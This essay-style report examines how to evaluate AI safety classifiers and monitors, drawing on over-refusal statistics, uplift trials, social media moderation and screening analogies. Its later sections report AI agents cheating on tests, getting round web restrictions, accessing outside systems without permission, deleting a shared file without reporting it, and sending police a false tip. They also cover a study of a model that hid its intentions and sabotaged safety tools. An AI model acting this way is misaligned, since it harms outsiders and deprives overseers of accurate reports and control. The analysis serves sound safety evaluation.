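Whether the instructions are worth using depends partly on how common harmful requests are. Suppose people send a million requests on sensitive subjects, of which 100 are harmful. The instructions would lead the model to handle about five more of the harmful requests safely and to refuse about 3,400 harmless ones. That is roughly 700 needless refusals for each additional harmful request handled safely. The ratio would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because Anthropic's harmless test prompts all deal with sensitive subjects.

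Anthropic accepted far more needless blocking when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a query is blocked, a less capable model answers instead, which is called a "fallback". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

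In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company says it checked that the new version still generally catches what it should. If so, Anthropic would still want to make at most about 15% of the original blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that a September update would also give some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. A company founder told Axios that the interventions were one reason users wanted to rely less on Claude. Anthropic's classifiers no longer cover users who leave for another company's model.

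A system can catch more harm without refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

A catch rate can depend on how researchers count refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences, including some from toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of the toxin sequences and 6.6% of the harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. The catch rate changes by a factor of about ten depending on whether researchers count refusals as detections or leave them out. The paper describes a refusal as "a policy response correlated with hazard rather than a hazard determination". Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to engage, and it rejected only one sequence, a harmless one that it said contained invalid letter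 codes.

### Breaking the rules and causing harm

A positive label on a training or test example usually means that the example breaks a policy. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, it means that an exchange contains harmful content the model should refuse. When Anthropic measured how often Fable 5.1's classifiers block defensive programming, it had a language model apply a policy to decide which sessions were purely defensive. Such labels describe the text of a conversation, not whether anyone went on to cause harm or would have done so.

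A company can therefore turn a correct block into a false positive by changing its policy. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 blocked requests to find vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1's safeguards allow these requests but still block the same work on compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs too. The correct label can also depend on who makes the request. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, so a vetted biologist can get answers that the classifier would block for unvetted users.

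Some answers that break the rules may reduce harm. On the harmful-request test, Fable 5.1 alone scored almost two percentage points below Anthropic's previous release, mostly because of its answers about illegal drugs. In one answer, the model declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but the graders marked them as failures because they contained procedural detail. Anthropic says it grades strictly to see a wider variety of possible failures. Strict grading is sensible for finding weaknesses, but a model with a higher score would not necessarily cause fewer injuries.

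Yes-or-no labels are especially poorly suited to requests that have both good and bad uses. OpenAI made this point in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, noting that a model can often answer such requests safely in general terms. The company trained GPT-5 to give the safe part of an answer where possible. A partial answer is neither a block nor a miss, so a count of blocks leaves it out.

A request can violate policy without leading to harm, which makes the base-rate problem worse. The imaginary system in the first section raised about 5,100 flags, of which 95 were correct. If one in five of those 95 requests would have led to harm had the model answered, only 19 flags, or about one in 270, could have prevented harm. One in five is an assumption, and the true figure may be much lower.

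Many people who ask a forbidden question are curious, or want to see whether the model will answer. Others would like to do harm but lack the money, materials or skill. Neither group would have caused harm even if the model had answered, so blocking them resembles treating an overdiagnosed tumour. Blocking a capable attacker who then finds the answer in a textbook or another company's model resembles treating a dangerous tumour unsuccessfully. If 10 of the 19 dangerous users found the answer elsewhere, the system would have prevented nine harms with its 5,100 flags.

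Counting flags can also underestimate how much harm a classifier prevents, because people who expect to be blocked may never make the request. A classifier that deterred every attacker would have no correct flags.

### When one prevented case is enough

In its account of the safeguards, Anthropic defends its broad biology blocks by arguing that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic and that the model could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. To show that some dangerous users have the means to act, it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

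Some invented figures show how strong this argument can be. Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges a day and blocks 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If each needless block costs a user $5 in lost time and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the classifier is worthwhile if it prevents one catastrophe every two billion blocks, or about one every 110 years.

The conclusion depends on what a block costs. If each one costs $500, the classifier would have to prevent a catastrophe about every 13 months. Blocks on professional research could plausibly cost that much. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and points out that scientists must grow the pathogen they want to stop in order to make a live vaccine. Yet its classifiers block Fable from helping with professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development. The company counts these blocks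 as correct, although many must affect legitimate researchers, and it is developing ways to give those researchers access.

Each widening of the classifier also needs its own justification. Anthropic's rules block a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. A classifier that prevents a catastrophe may be worth having, but widening its margin is worthwhile only if the additional blocks also prevent harm. Anthropic replies that it accepted the needless blocks because it had no precise classifier ready in June, and waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

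The argument also does not extend to every kind of blocked request. Bad advice about drugs can kill someone but cannot cause a pandemic, so a company that blocks thousands of harmless questions about drugs needs evidence that its blocks prevent harm more often than blocks meant to prevent a pandemic would have to. Even for catastrophes, the result depends on the chance that a block prevents one, and such rare harms need other methods of evaluation.

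### Does access to a model help novices?

A block can prevent harm only if the model's answer would have made a difference. Researchers have tested this by comparing the performance of novices who have access to AI models with that of novices who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of the two groups. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

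Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On one of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

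So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant result if the model doubled the odds of success. When they pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core series, with an uncertainty interval of 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

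The ratio gives a rough estimate of how many successes blocking could prevent. If people are 1.32 times as likely to succeed with AI, about a quarter of the successes with AI would not have happened without it. At the top of the margin of error, the share is 57%. At the bottom, AI makes success less likely, so blocking prevents nothing. Even these figures overstate what a real classifier prevents, because the group without AI had no access to any company's model, while a real classifier covers only its owner's models.

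Written and computer-based tasks gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. By the same arithmetic as before, about three quarters of the correct answers from novices with AI depended on it.

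Only the 47 participants with a technical background were randomly assigned to a condition. The other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. Everyone knew which condition they were in, which may have affected their effort. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards, so the safeguards of the time would have prevented little of this gain.

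The two studies are compatible if a lack of practical skill is the main obstacle for novices in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some of these skills better from demonstrations than from text, and that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. If so, a blocked answer matters less to a novice than a written test implies. It may matter more to someone who has the practical skills but lacks a particular piece of knowledge, but neither study tested such people.

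Models have also improved since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Anthropic had already run small trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, which Zhang and colleagues say found a notable benefit in planning tasks related to biological weapons. The results contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, though it said this is hard to establish with confidence. Its published evidence is mostly expert ratings and computer-based tests, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to distrust such measures.

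All these trials measure success at a task, which is a surrogate for harm. To estimate how many attacks a classifier prevents, a company would also need to know how many people would attempt one.

### The longer record of social media

Social media companies have removed harmful posts and published figures about it for much longer than AI companies have blocked prompts. *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an outside dataset of figures from the owner of Facebook and Instagram, goes back to 2017. It includes two very different measures. The proactive rate is the share of the violating content Meta acted on that the company found before any user reported it. Prevalence is the share of all content views that were of violating content.

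Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. That 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many the company missed. The rate would be the same whether scammers had posted 170 million advertisements, nearly all of which Meta caught, or a billion, most of which it missed. It would also rise if users stopped reporting scams.

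Prevalence is closer to an outcome because it measures how much harmful content got through. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the rise to world events. Over the same period, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10% to 0.11% down to 0.07% to 0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement.

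But prevalence depends on Meta's definition of a violation and on the people who apply it. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better-trained reviewers labelling the samples differently. Prevalence also counts every view of violating content equally, whether or not it hurt anyone.

Meta's error rate is much lower as a share of all posts than as a share of its enforcement decisions. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in that quarter, and less than 0.1% by mistake. By mid-2026, about 91% of its enforcement decisions on Facebook were correct, so about one in 11 was wrong. Even a mistake rate of 0.05% of all posts would mean 100 million wrongful removals if people posted 200 billion items.

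In 2025 Meta limited its proactive searches to violations of its most serious policies. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the company then removed far less content, while prevalence rose by small amounts in some areas. Many of the earlier removals may have prevented few views, though even a small percentage of views on Facebook is a very large number. Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules to permit some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people. Views of those posts no longer count toward prevalence, so people could see more of them without prevalence rising.

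Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, tried to measure how much engagement was prevented by removing posts. They studied about two million Facebook posts from 2,551 American news publishers and commentators around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Daily records showed roughly when each removed post disappeared. The researchers then estimated how many more likes, shares and comments it would have received, based on how engagement with surviving posts from the same page had grown over time. They tested the method by treating 10,000 surviving posts as if they had been deleted, and its total error was under 5%.

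In the three weeks before the riot, 3,843 posts disappeared, typically about 21 hours after publication. Most of their audience had seen them by then, since 78% of ordinary posts received at least four fifths of their engagement within a day. The removals prevented an estimated 21.2% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have received. Viral posts, of which there were 61, accounted for 45% of the engagement with removed posts. In the hour before its typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 engagements, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary post. Removing a few viral posts sooner would therefore have prevented more engagement than removing many ordinary ones.

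On 12 January Facebook began removing older posts too, and daily removals roughly tripled. Removing posts more than 30 hours after publication prevented only 0.6% of the engagement they would otherwise have received. These late removals made up almost half of all removals in those four days, but the study's figures imply that they accounted for only about 3% of the engagement prevented.

The method probably exaggerates the benefit of the removals it covers, because a post could stay up for up to a day after the researchers last saw it. But it cannot detect posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and it may miss those removed within hours, where moderation prevents the most. The researchers also could not see who had deleted a post, although the pattern suggested it was usually Facebook. An AI classifier that stops an answer before the user reads it resembles a block before publication,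 so it avoids the delay that made many of Facebook's removals useless.

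## Monitoring systems: alerts about people and about AI agents

Most monitoring systems raise an alert and leave a person to decide what to do, whereas a safety classifier can block an answer without human help. The value of a monitoring system therefore depends on the person's response as well as the alert's accuracy, as hospitals found with kidney and sepsis alerts. Schools and police forces have used similar systems for years, and AI developers now use them to watch their own models.

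### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction used the Dropout Early Warning System to give schools a risk score for every student in grades six to nine. The system calculated the scores from more than 40 facts about each student, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The department said the predictions could lead to help that would stop students from dropping out.

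Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of records. The system sorted students accurately by their risk of dropping out. To estimate its effect on graduation, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cut-off for a higher-risk label, who were nearly alike except for the label. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not reliably rule out that it had no benefit. The comparison also doesn't measure any benefit to students whose scores were far from a cut-off.

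The result was probably weak partly because the department never told schools how to act on the scores. It also did not systematically record what schools did, so nobody can tell whether they offered help that failed or offered no extra help.

An invented example shows how much the response matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students are going to drop out, and the system flags 80 of them. If schools help all 80 and the help works for one in ten, eight more students graduate and the graduation rate rises from 90% to 90.8%. With the same help, a perfect system that flagged all 100 would raise the rate to 91%. Keeping the original system but doubling the help's success rate would raise it to 91.6%.

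Effective help also makes the predictions look less accurate. If 80 of every 100 flagged students would have dropped out, and schools keep half of those 80 enrolled, only 40% of the flags will appear correct. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would prefer a school that ignored the warnings, because 80% of its flags would appear correct.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently without scoring individual students, by choosing schools and districts where many students drop out. If a student's surroundings largely determine the risk of dropping out, a more accurate individual score adds little to what officials already know.

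### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire and alerts police to its location. Its maker said the system reduces shootings by helping police collect evidence, seize guns and solve cases, according to The Columbia Chronicle's *Chicago Inspector General report questions ShotSpotter's value; ACLU concerned*. Chicago's police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, or about 97 a day.

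*CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, reports that officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all responses to alerts. The share is 10.9% when counting only the 41,830 alerts for which police had recorded a result. About 2% of alerts led directly to officers stopping someone.

The other 90% were not necessarily false positives, because someone may have fired a gun and left with any evidence before the police arrived. The 9.1% therefore measures how often police completed one step in the maker's own account of how alerts reduce shootings, not how accurately the microphones identify gunfire.

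WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* reports the watchdog's finding that the alerts had also changed how some officers treat residents in areas where alerts are frequent. The watchdog concluded that the police should be able to show the system's benefit if they wanted to keep paying for it.

Studies of shootings elsewhere have found little benefit from gunshot detection. Doucette and colleagues (2021) compared 68 large metropolitan counties in the United States between 1999 and 2016 and found that ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Piza and colleagues (2024) compared streets covered by gunshot detection in Kansas City, Missouri, with matched streets elsewhere in the city. Police collected more ballistic evidence, such as shell casings, in the covered area, but shootings did not measurably decline.

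Timing helps explain the difference. The microphones may alert police minutes before anyone calls, but the gun has already gone off. The alert can prevent only later shootings, and only if the evidence leads to an arrest or deters someone. It might also save a victim's life by bringing help sooner, but counts of shell casings and shootings would not show that benefit.

### What the published rates for AI agents measure

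AI developers and independent testers publish figures on how often AI agents misbehave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a safety evaluation should measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. Many published figures cover only frequency.

Gray Swan, a security startup, tests AI models for reward hacking, or passing a check or earning a high score without doing the task properly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences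 between models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for that.

Gray Swan's rate counts behaviours regardless of how much damage they cause. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. That run adds as much to the rate as one in which an agent tampers with its own score and damages nothing else. Suppose one model cheats in 1% of runs and causes $10,000 of damage each time, while another cheats in 60% of runs and causes $10 of damage each time. The first costs its users an average of $100 per run, and the second $6.

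Comparisons of detection rates also depend on the denominator. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Kouremetis contrasts this with an audit by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from the same benchmark. But only 41.5% of Kouremetis's runs succeeded, so successful runs with cheating were about 15% of all runs. That is still about 50 times the NIST rate, and differences in models, test conditions and detection methods may account for much of the gap.

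Problems look rarer when they are counted per response than per task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that the company's monitoring found its Mythos Preview model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each response carried the same independent risk, an agent that gave 200 responses per task would get around a restriction in about 2% of tasks.

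Most of these figures come from monitors, which are detection systems with their own errors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its tests and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". A better monitor can raise the published cheating rate even when actual cheating falls. If a model cheats in 4% of runs and the monitor catches half of these cases, the published rate is 2%. If the next model cheats in 3% of runs and an improved monitor catches 90% of them, the published rate rises to 2.7%.

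Reports of real incidents provide better evidence about severity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A simple scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. That is one serious incident for every 2.3 million flags, so the number of flags is almost useless as a measure of harm.

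Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring but limited evidence, because a search that missed 30% of such incidents would still have about a 24% chance of finding all four.

UK AISI's own tests also affected outsiders. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. This figure is closer to a measure of damage than a cheating rate is, but it doesn't show how much each person or organisation lost.

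*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It withheld the names of the organisations at their request and to protect their systems, so outsiders cannot easily check its judgement of the damage.

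Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents and uses a language model to classify them. About 41% describe no real damage and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than a skipped test, so severe cases may make up a smaller share of misbehaviour in general. Redrawing the severity categories could also make each category look milder without preventing any damage, as in stage migration.

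| Figure | What it counts | Severity | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan: 0.8% to 62.8% | Test runs with cheating | Not included in the rate | Not measured |
| Kouremetis: 37.1% | Successful test runs with cheating | Not included in the rate | Not measured |
| Anthropic: four incidents | Unauthorised access to real systems | Used to decide which cases count | Access confirmed, losses not totalled |
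| Anthropic: nine of 43 runs | Runs that affected outsiders | Not included in the count | Present in all nine, amount not given |
| Anthropic: four categories | Kinds of behaviour, with no rate | Compared with earlier incidents | Described as minimal |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild: 3.4% | Severe cases among public complaints | Rated by a language model | As users described it |

### What a harmless incident reveals

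Most of the behaviour in these figures did little damage. Whether it matters depends partly on what it shows about the model. The most worrying interpretation is that the model is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with its developers' intended goals.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming repeats the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach language to apes in the 1970s. In one famous anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Washoe may have invented a name for the swan, or may simply have signed for the water and then for the bird. Summerfield and colleagues say that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They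 recommend that researchers who study scheming avoid these faults.

Their argument implies that a striking transcript of a model deceiving someone is weak evidence of a hidden goal. The model may have been playing a role the scenario suggested, like the blackmailer in the earlier example, or following its instructions too literally. A researcher would need to change one feature of the scenario at a time to find out.

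Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. In some of them, groups of agents differed only in how a teammate's cheating solution was labelled. Nearly every agent copied a solution labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents who saw it still cheated. Detecting and rejecting a cheat therefore did not stop it from spreading to other agents.

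These experiments answer much of the objection about anecdotes, but they do not show scheming. An agent may copy a cheat because it treats the shared record as a guide to what works. Other evidence of intent is mixed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the year's cases look deliberate and premeditated. It also cites a study in which 72% of episodes included an explicit written rationale, suggesting that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that considers its shortcut legitimate may plan it carefully without hiding anything.

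One argument for worrying about harmless incidents does not depend on scheming. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* argues that training selects models for scoring well with whatever grades them, which may differ from doing what the user asked. Skipping a failing test and deleting a user's files would then have the same cause. On this view, a harmless cheat is like a small tumour of a type known to grow, and people should treat it before a more capable model has the chance to do more harm.

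Some evidence suggests that the behaviour carries over. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which an experimental model trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

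However, when the researchers in that study described cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Two models with the same cheating rate could therefore present different risks, depending on how they learned to cheat.

AI agents that cheat on a test can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that they were trying to find the answers to the test. A less capable model with the same aim might only have run a failed web search. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a similar warning from UK AISI that more capable models could find methods that do more damage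 and are harder to detect, even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

The two arguments are compatible. Summerfield and colleagues question whether researchers can infer hidden goals from the available evidence, while the reply depends only on a behaviour recurring and becoming more harmful as models become more capable. An agent that deletes a company's files to pass a check does the same damage whatever its motive.

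Motive matters when interpreting a low rate of cheating on tests. If a model cheats out of habit, a low rate on varied tests is a reasonable sign that it will seldom cheat at work. A scheming model could recognise the tests and behave well on them, so the same rate would be much less reassuring. Testers could check whether habits seen in tests carry over to real work by seeing whether the models that cheat most in harmless tests also cause the most damage in use. A strong correlation would support using harmless cheating as a warning sign, though the sign could still fail for a model trained differently.

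### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

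The police then searched their records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never passed on to them, so it apparently took no investigator's time. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger at not learning of it for months.

If the only outcome that matters is the damage from this tip, Anthropic's delay did no harm. Finding the tip the next day would have led to the same result, so 80 days of lead time would have had no value. By the same standard, finding the tip was overdiagnosis.

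The police still had good reason to object. The tip was harmless because of how the website handled spam, not because of Anthropic's safeguards, and a more convincing tip might have got through. It could then have taken detectives away from real leads or given a grieving family false hope. Nobody could check whether that had happened until Anthropic told the police. People may also reasonably expect a company to tell them when its system has given them false information, even if it did no harm.

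The delay looks more harmful if the problem to detect is the model's tendency to submit forms on real websites. Suppose an agent sends one false tip a week to different police forces, and one in ten gets past their filters. Over 81 days it would send about 12 tips, and on average about one would reach an investigator. Stopping the agent after the first week would prevent most of that harm, even if the first tip went straight to spam. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but it could respond to this case only after discovering what the model had done.

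## Does the argument from screening carry over to AI?

The argument against judging detection systems by what they detect has four premises:

1. Detections can rise while harm does not fall.
2. Some correct detections concern problems that would never have caused harm.
3. Acting on detections has costs.
4. Evaluations that reward detections take no account of premises 1 to 3.

If these are true, such an evaluation can rank a worse system above a better one.

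Kaul and Khurshid make a version of this argument about medical AI. They cite trials of breast, prostate and lung screening that found less benefit than doctors had expected, and warn that a model built purely for sensitivity can become disconnected from patients' outcomes. *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, an essay by the blogger wildetruth, goes much further, grouping mammography with lie detectors and the scanning of private messages and arguing that mass screening for rare problems is bound to fail when tests are uncertain and follow-up does harm. That is too strong, because CT scans of heavy smokers reduced deaths even though most heavy smokers do not have lung cancer. The four premises imply only that a count of detections can mislead. Applying them to vulnerability finders, safety classifiers and monitoring systems is mostly reasoning by analogy.

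### How the worse tool can win

Suppose a company's program contains 1,250 flaws, and attackers would eventually use 25 of them, each in one attack costing $50,000. Fixing a flaw costs $1,000. Two AI tools scan the program. Neither gives false alarms, and the company fixes every flaw they report.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws found | 1,000 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 16% |
| Attacks prevented | 10 | 20 |
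| Losses prevented | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of fixes | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Net benefit | −$500,000 | $800,000 |

An evaluator who counted real flaws would rate tool A five times as highly as tool B, although tool A leaves the company worse off than no scan at all. Checking for false positives would not help, because neither tool produces any. In general:

net benefit = flaws found × (share attackers would use × loss per attack − cost per fix)

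Fixing every flaw a tool finds is worthwhile only if attackers would have used more than 2% of them. They would have used 1% of the flaws tool A finds and 10% of those tool B finds. If the share were the same for both tools and above 2%, counting flaws would correctly identify the better tool. The argument therefore depends on systems finding different mixtures of problems. AI polyp detectors are a real example, since the extra growths they find are mostly small.

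### More detections, the same number of attacks

Project Glasswing offers a partial test of whether AI detections can rise without harm falling. Anthropic gave some large American firms early access to its Mythos model, while its rules excluded Chinese companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms and found that those with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the others. To study attacks, Mosk also compared them with 26 large firms outside China that initially lacked access. The firms with Mythos disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch.

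The share of disclosed flaws that attackers used went down. Mosk attributes the fall to dilution rather than better security, because the number of exploited flaws had stayed the same while the total grew. Diagnosing harmless tumours raises survival rates in the same way.

These results are consistent with the premise but do not establish it. Mosk's counts can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but not a moderate rise or fall. Before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months, so any benefit from denying them new ones would appear later. The number of exploited flaws is also only a surrogate for losses. The best support for the premise still comes from medicine, where researchers compared children screened for neuroblastoma with unscreened children and found no clear reduction in deaths.

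### Harmlessness depends on the attacker

Unlike tumours, attackers change their behaviour when people start looking for problems, so the share of software flaws that are harmless can change while the code stays the same. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), which argues that the supply of flaws is infinite, reports that fewer than 6% of them are ever used in attacks, but that figure comes from a time when attacks took more skilled labour. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) builds on Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was safe only because the few people able to attack it had better uses for their time, a protection that AI removes.

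Some official security judgements still assume that attacks cost as much as they used to. Under Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying product security, evaluators can approve a product with known, unfixed flaws if exploiting them would take more skill and time than the certificate covers. Sistany points out that evaluators revisit certificates when a product changes or a certificate expires, but not when attackers' time becomes cheaper.

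Making attacks easier can reverse the ranking of two tools. In the example, suppose new AI systems let attackers use one in ten of the flaws they would previously have left alone. Tool A would then prevent 109 attacks and tool B 38, for net benefits of $4.45 million and $1.7 million. Ranking the tools by the number of flaws they find would now give the right answer, although neither tool had changed.

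Adaptation can also make detections less valuable. If criminals learn which requests a safety classifier blocks, the most determined will rephrase theirs or use another model, and the classifier will mostly catch curious people. It could still block as many requests as before, and every block could be correct under the company's rules.

The harmless share is also hard to define because attackers can switch between flaws. If a program has 100 similar flaws and an attacker needs only one, each flaw looks harmless on its own, yet fixing all 100 prevents the attack. Nobody can therefore add up harmless flaws one by one, as doctors can with overdiagnosed tumours patient by patient. Mosk's data suggest that attackers do choose from a surplus. Relative to the large firms outside China, public code demonstrating how to exploit flaws grew roughly in step with disclosures, while actual attacks did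 not.

The argument's premise holds for AI too, because some of the flaws it detects would never have caused harm. But when an adversary is looking for flaws to exploit, the share that is harmless may change from one year to the next. Sepsis alerts and warnings that a student may drop out involve no adversary, so the argument applies to them much as it does in medicine.

### Shared fixes and the work that remains

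One software patch can protect everyone who installs it, whereas removing a tumour helps one patient. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that patching a flaw can permanently stop attackers from using it. A $10,000 fix that a million users install automatically costs one cent per user. Correcting an AI model works the same way, because every user gets the new version. But mistakes spread just as widely, as may have happened with rushed patches in the outages of November 2026.

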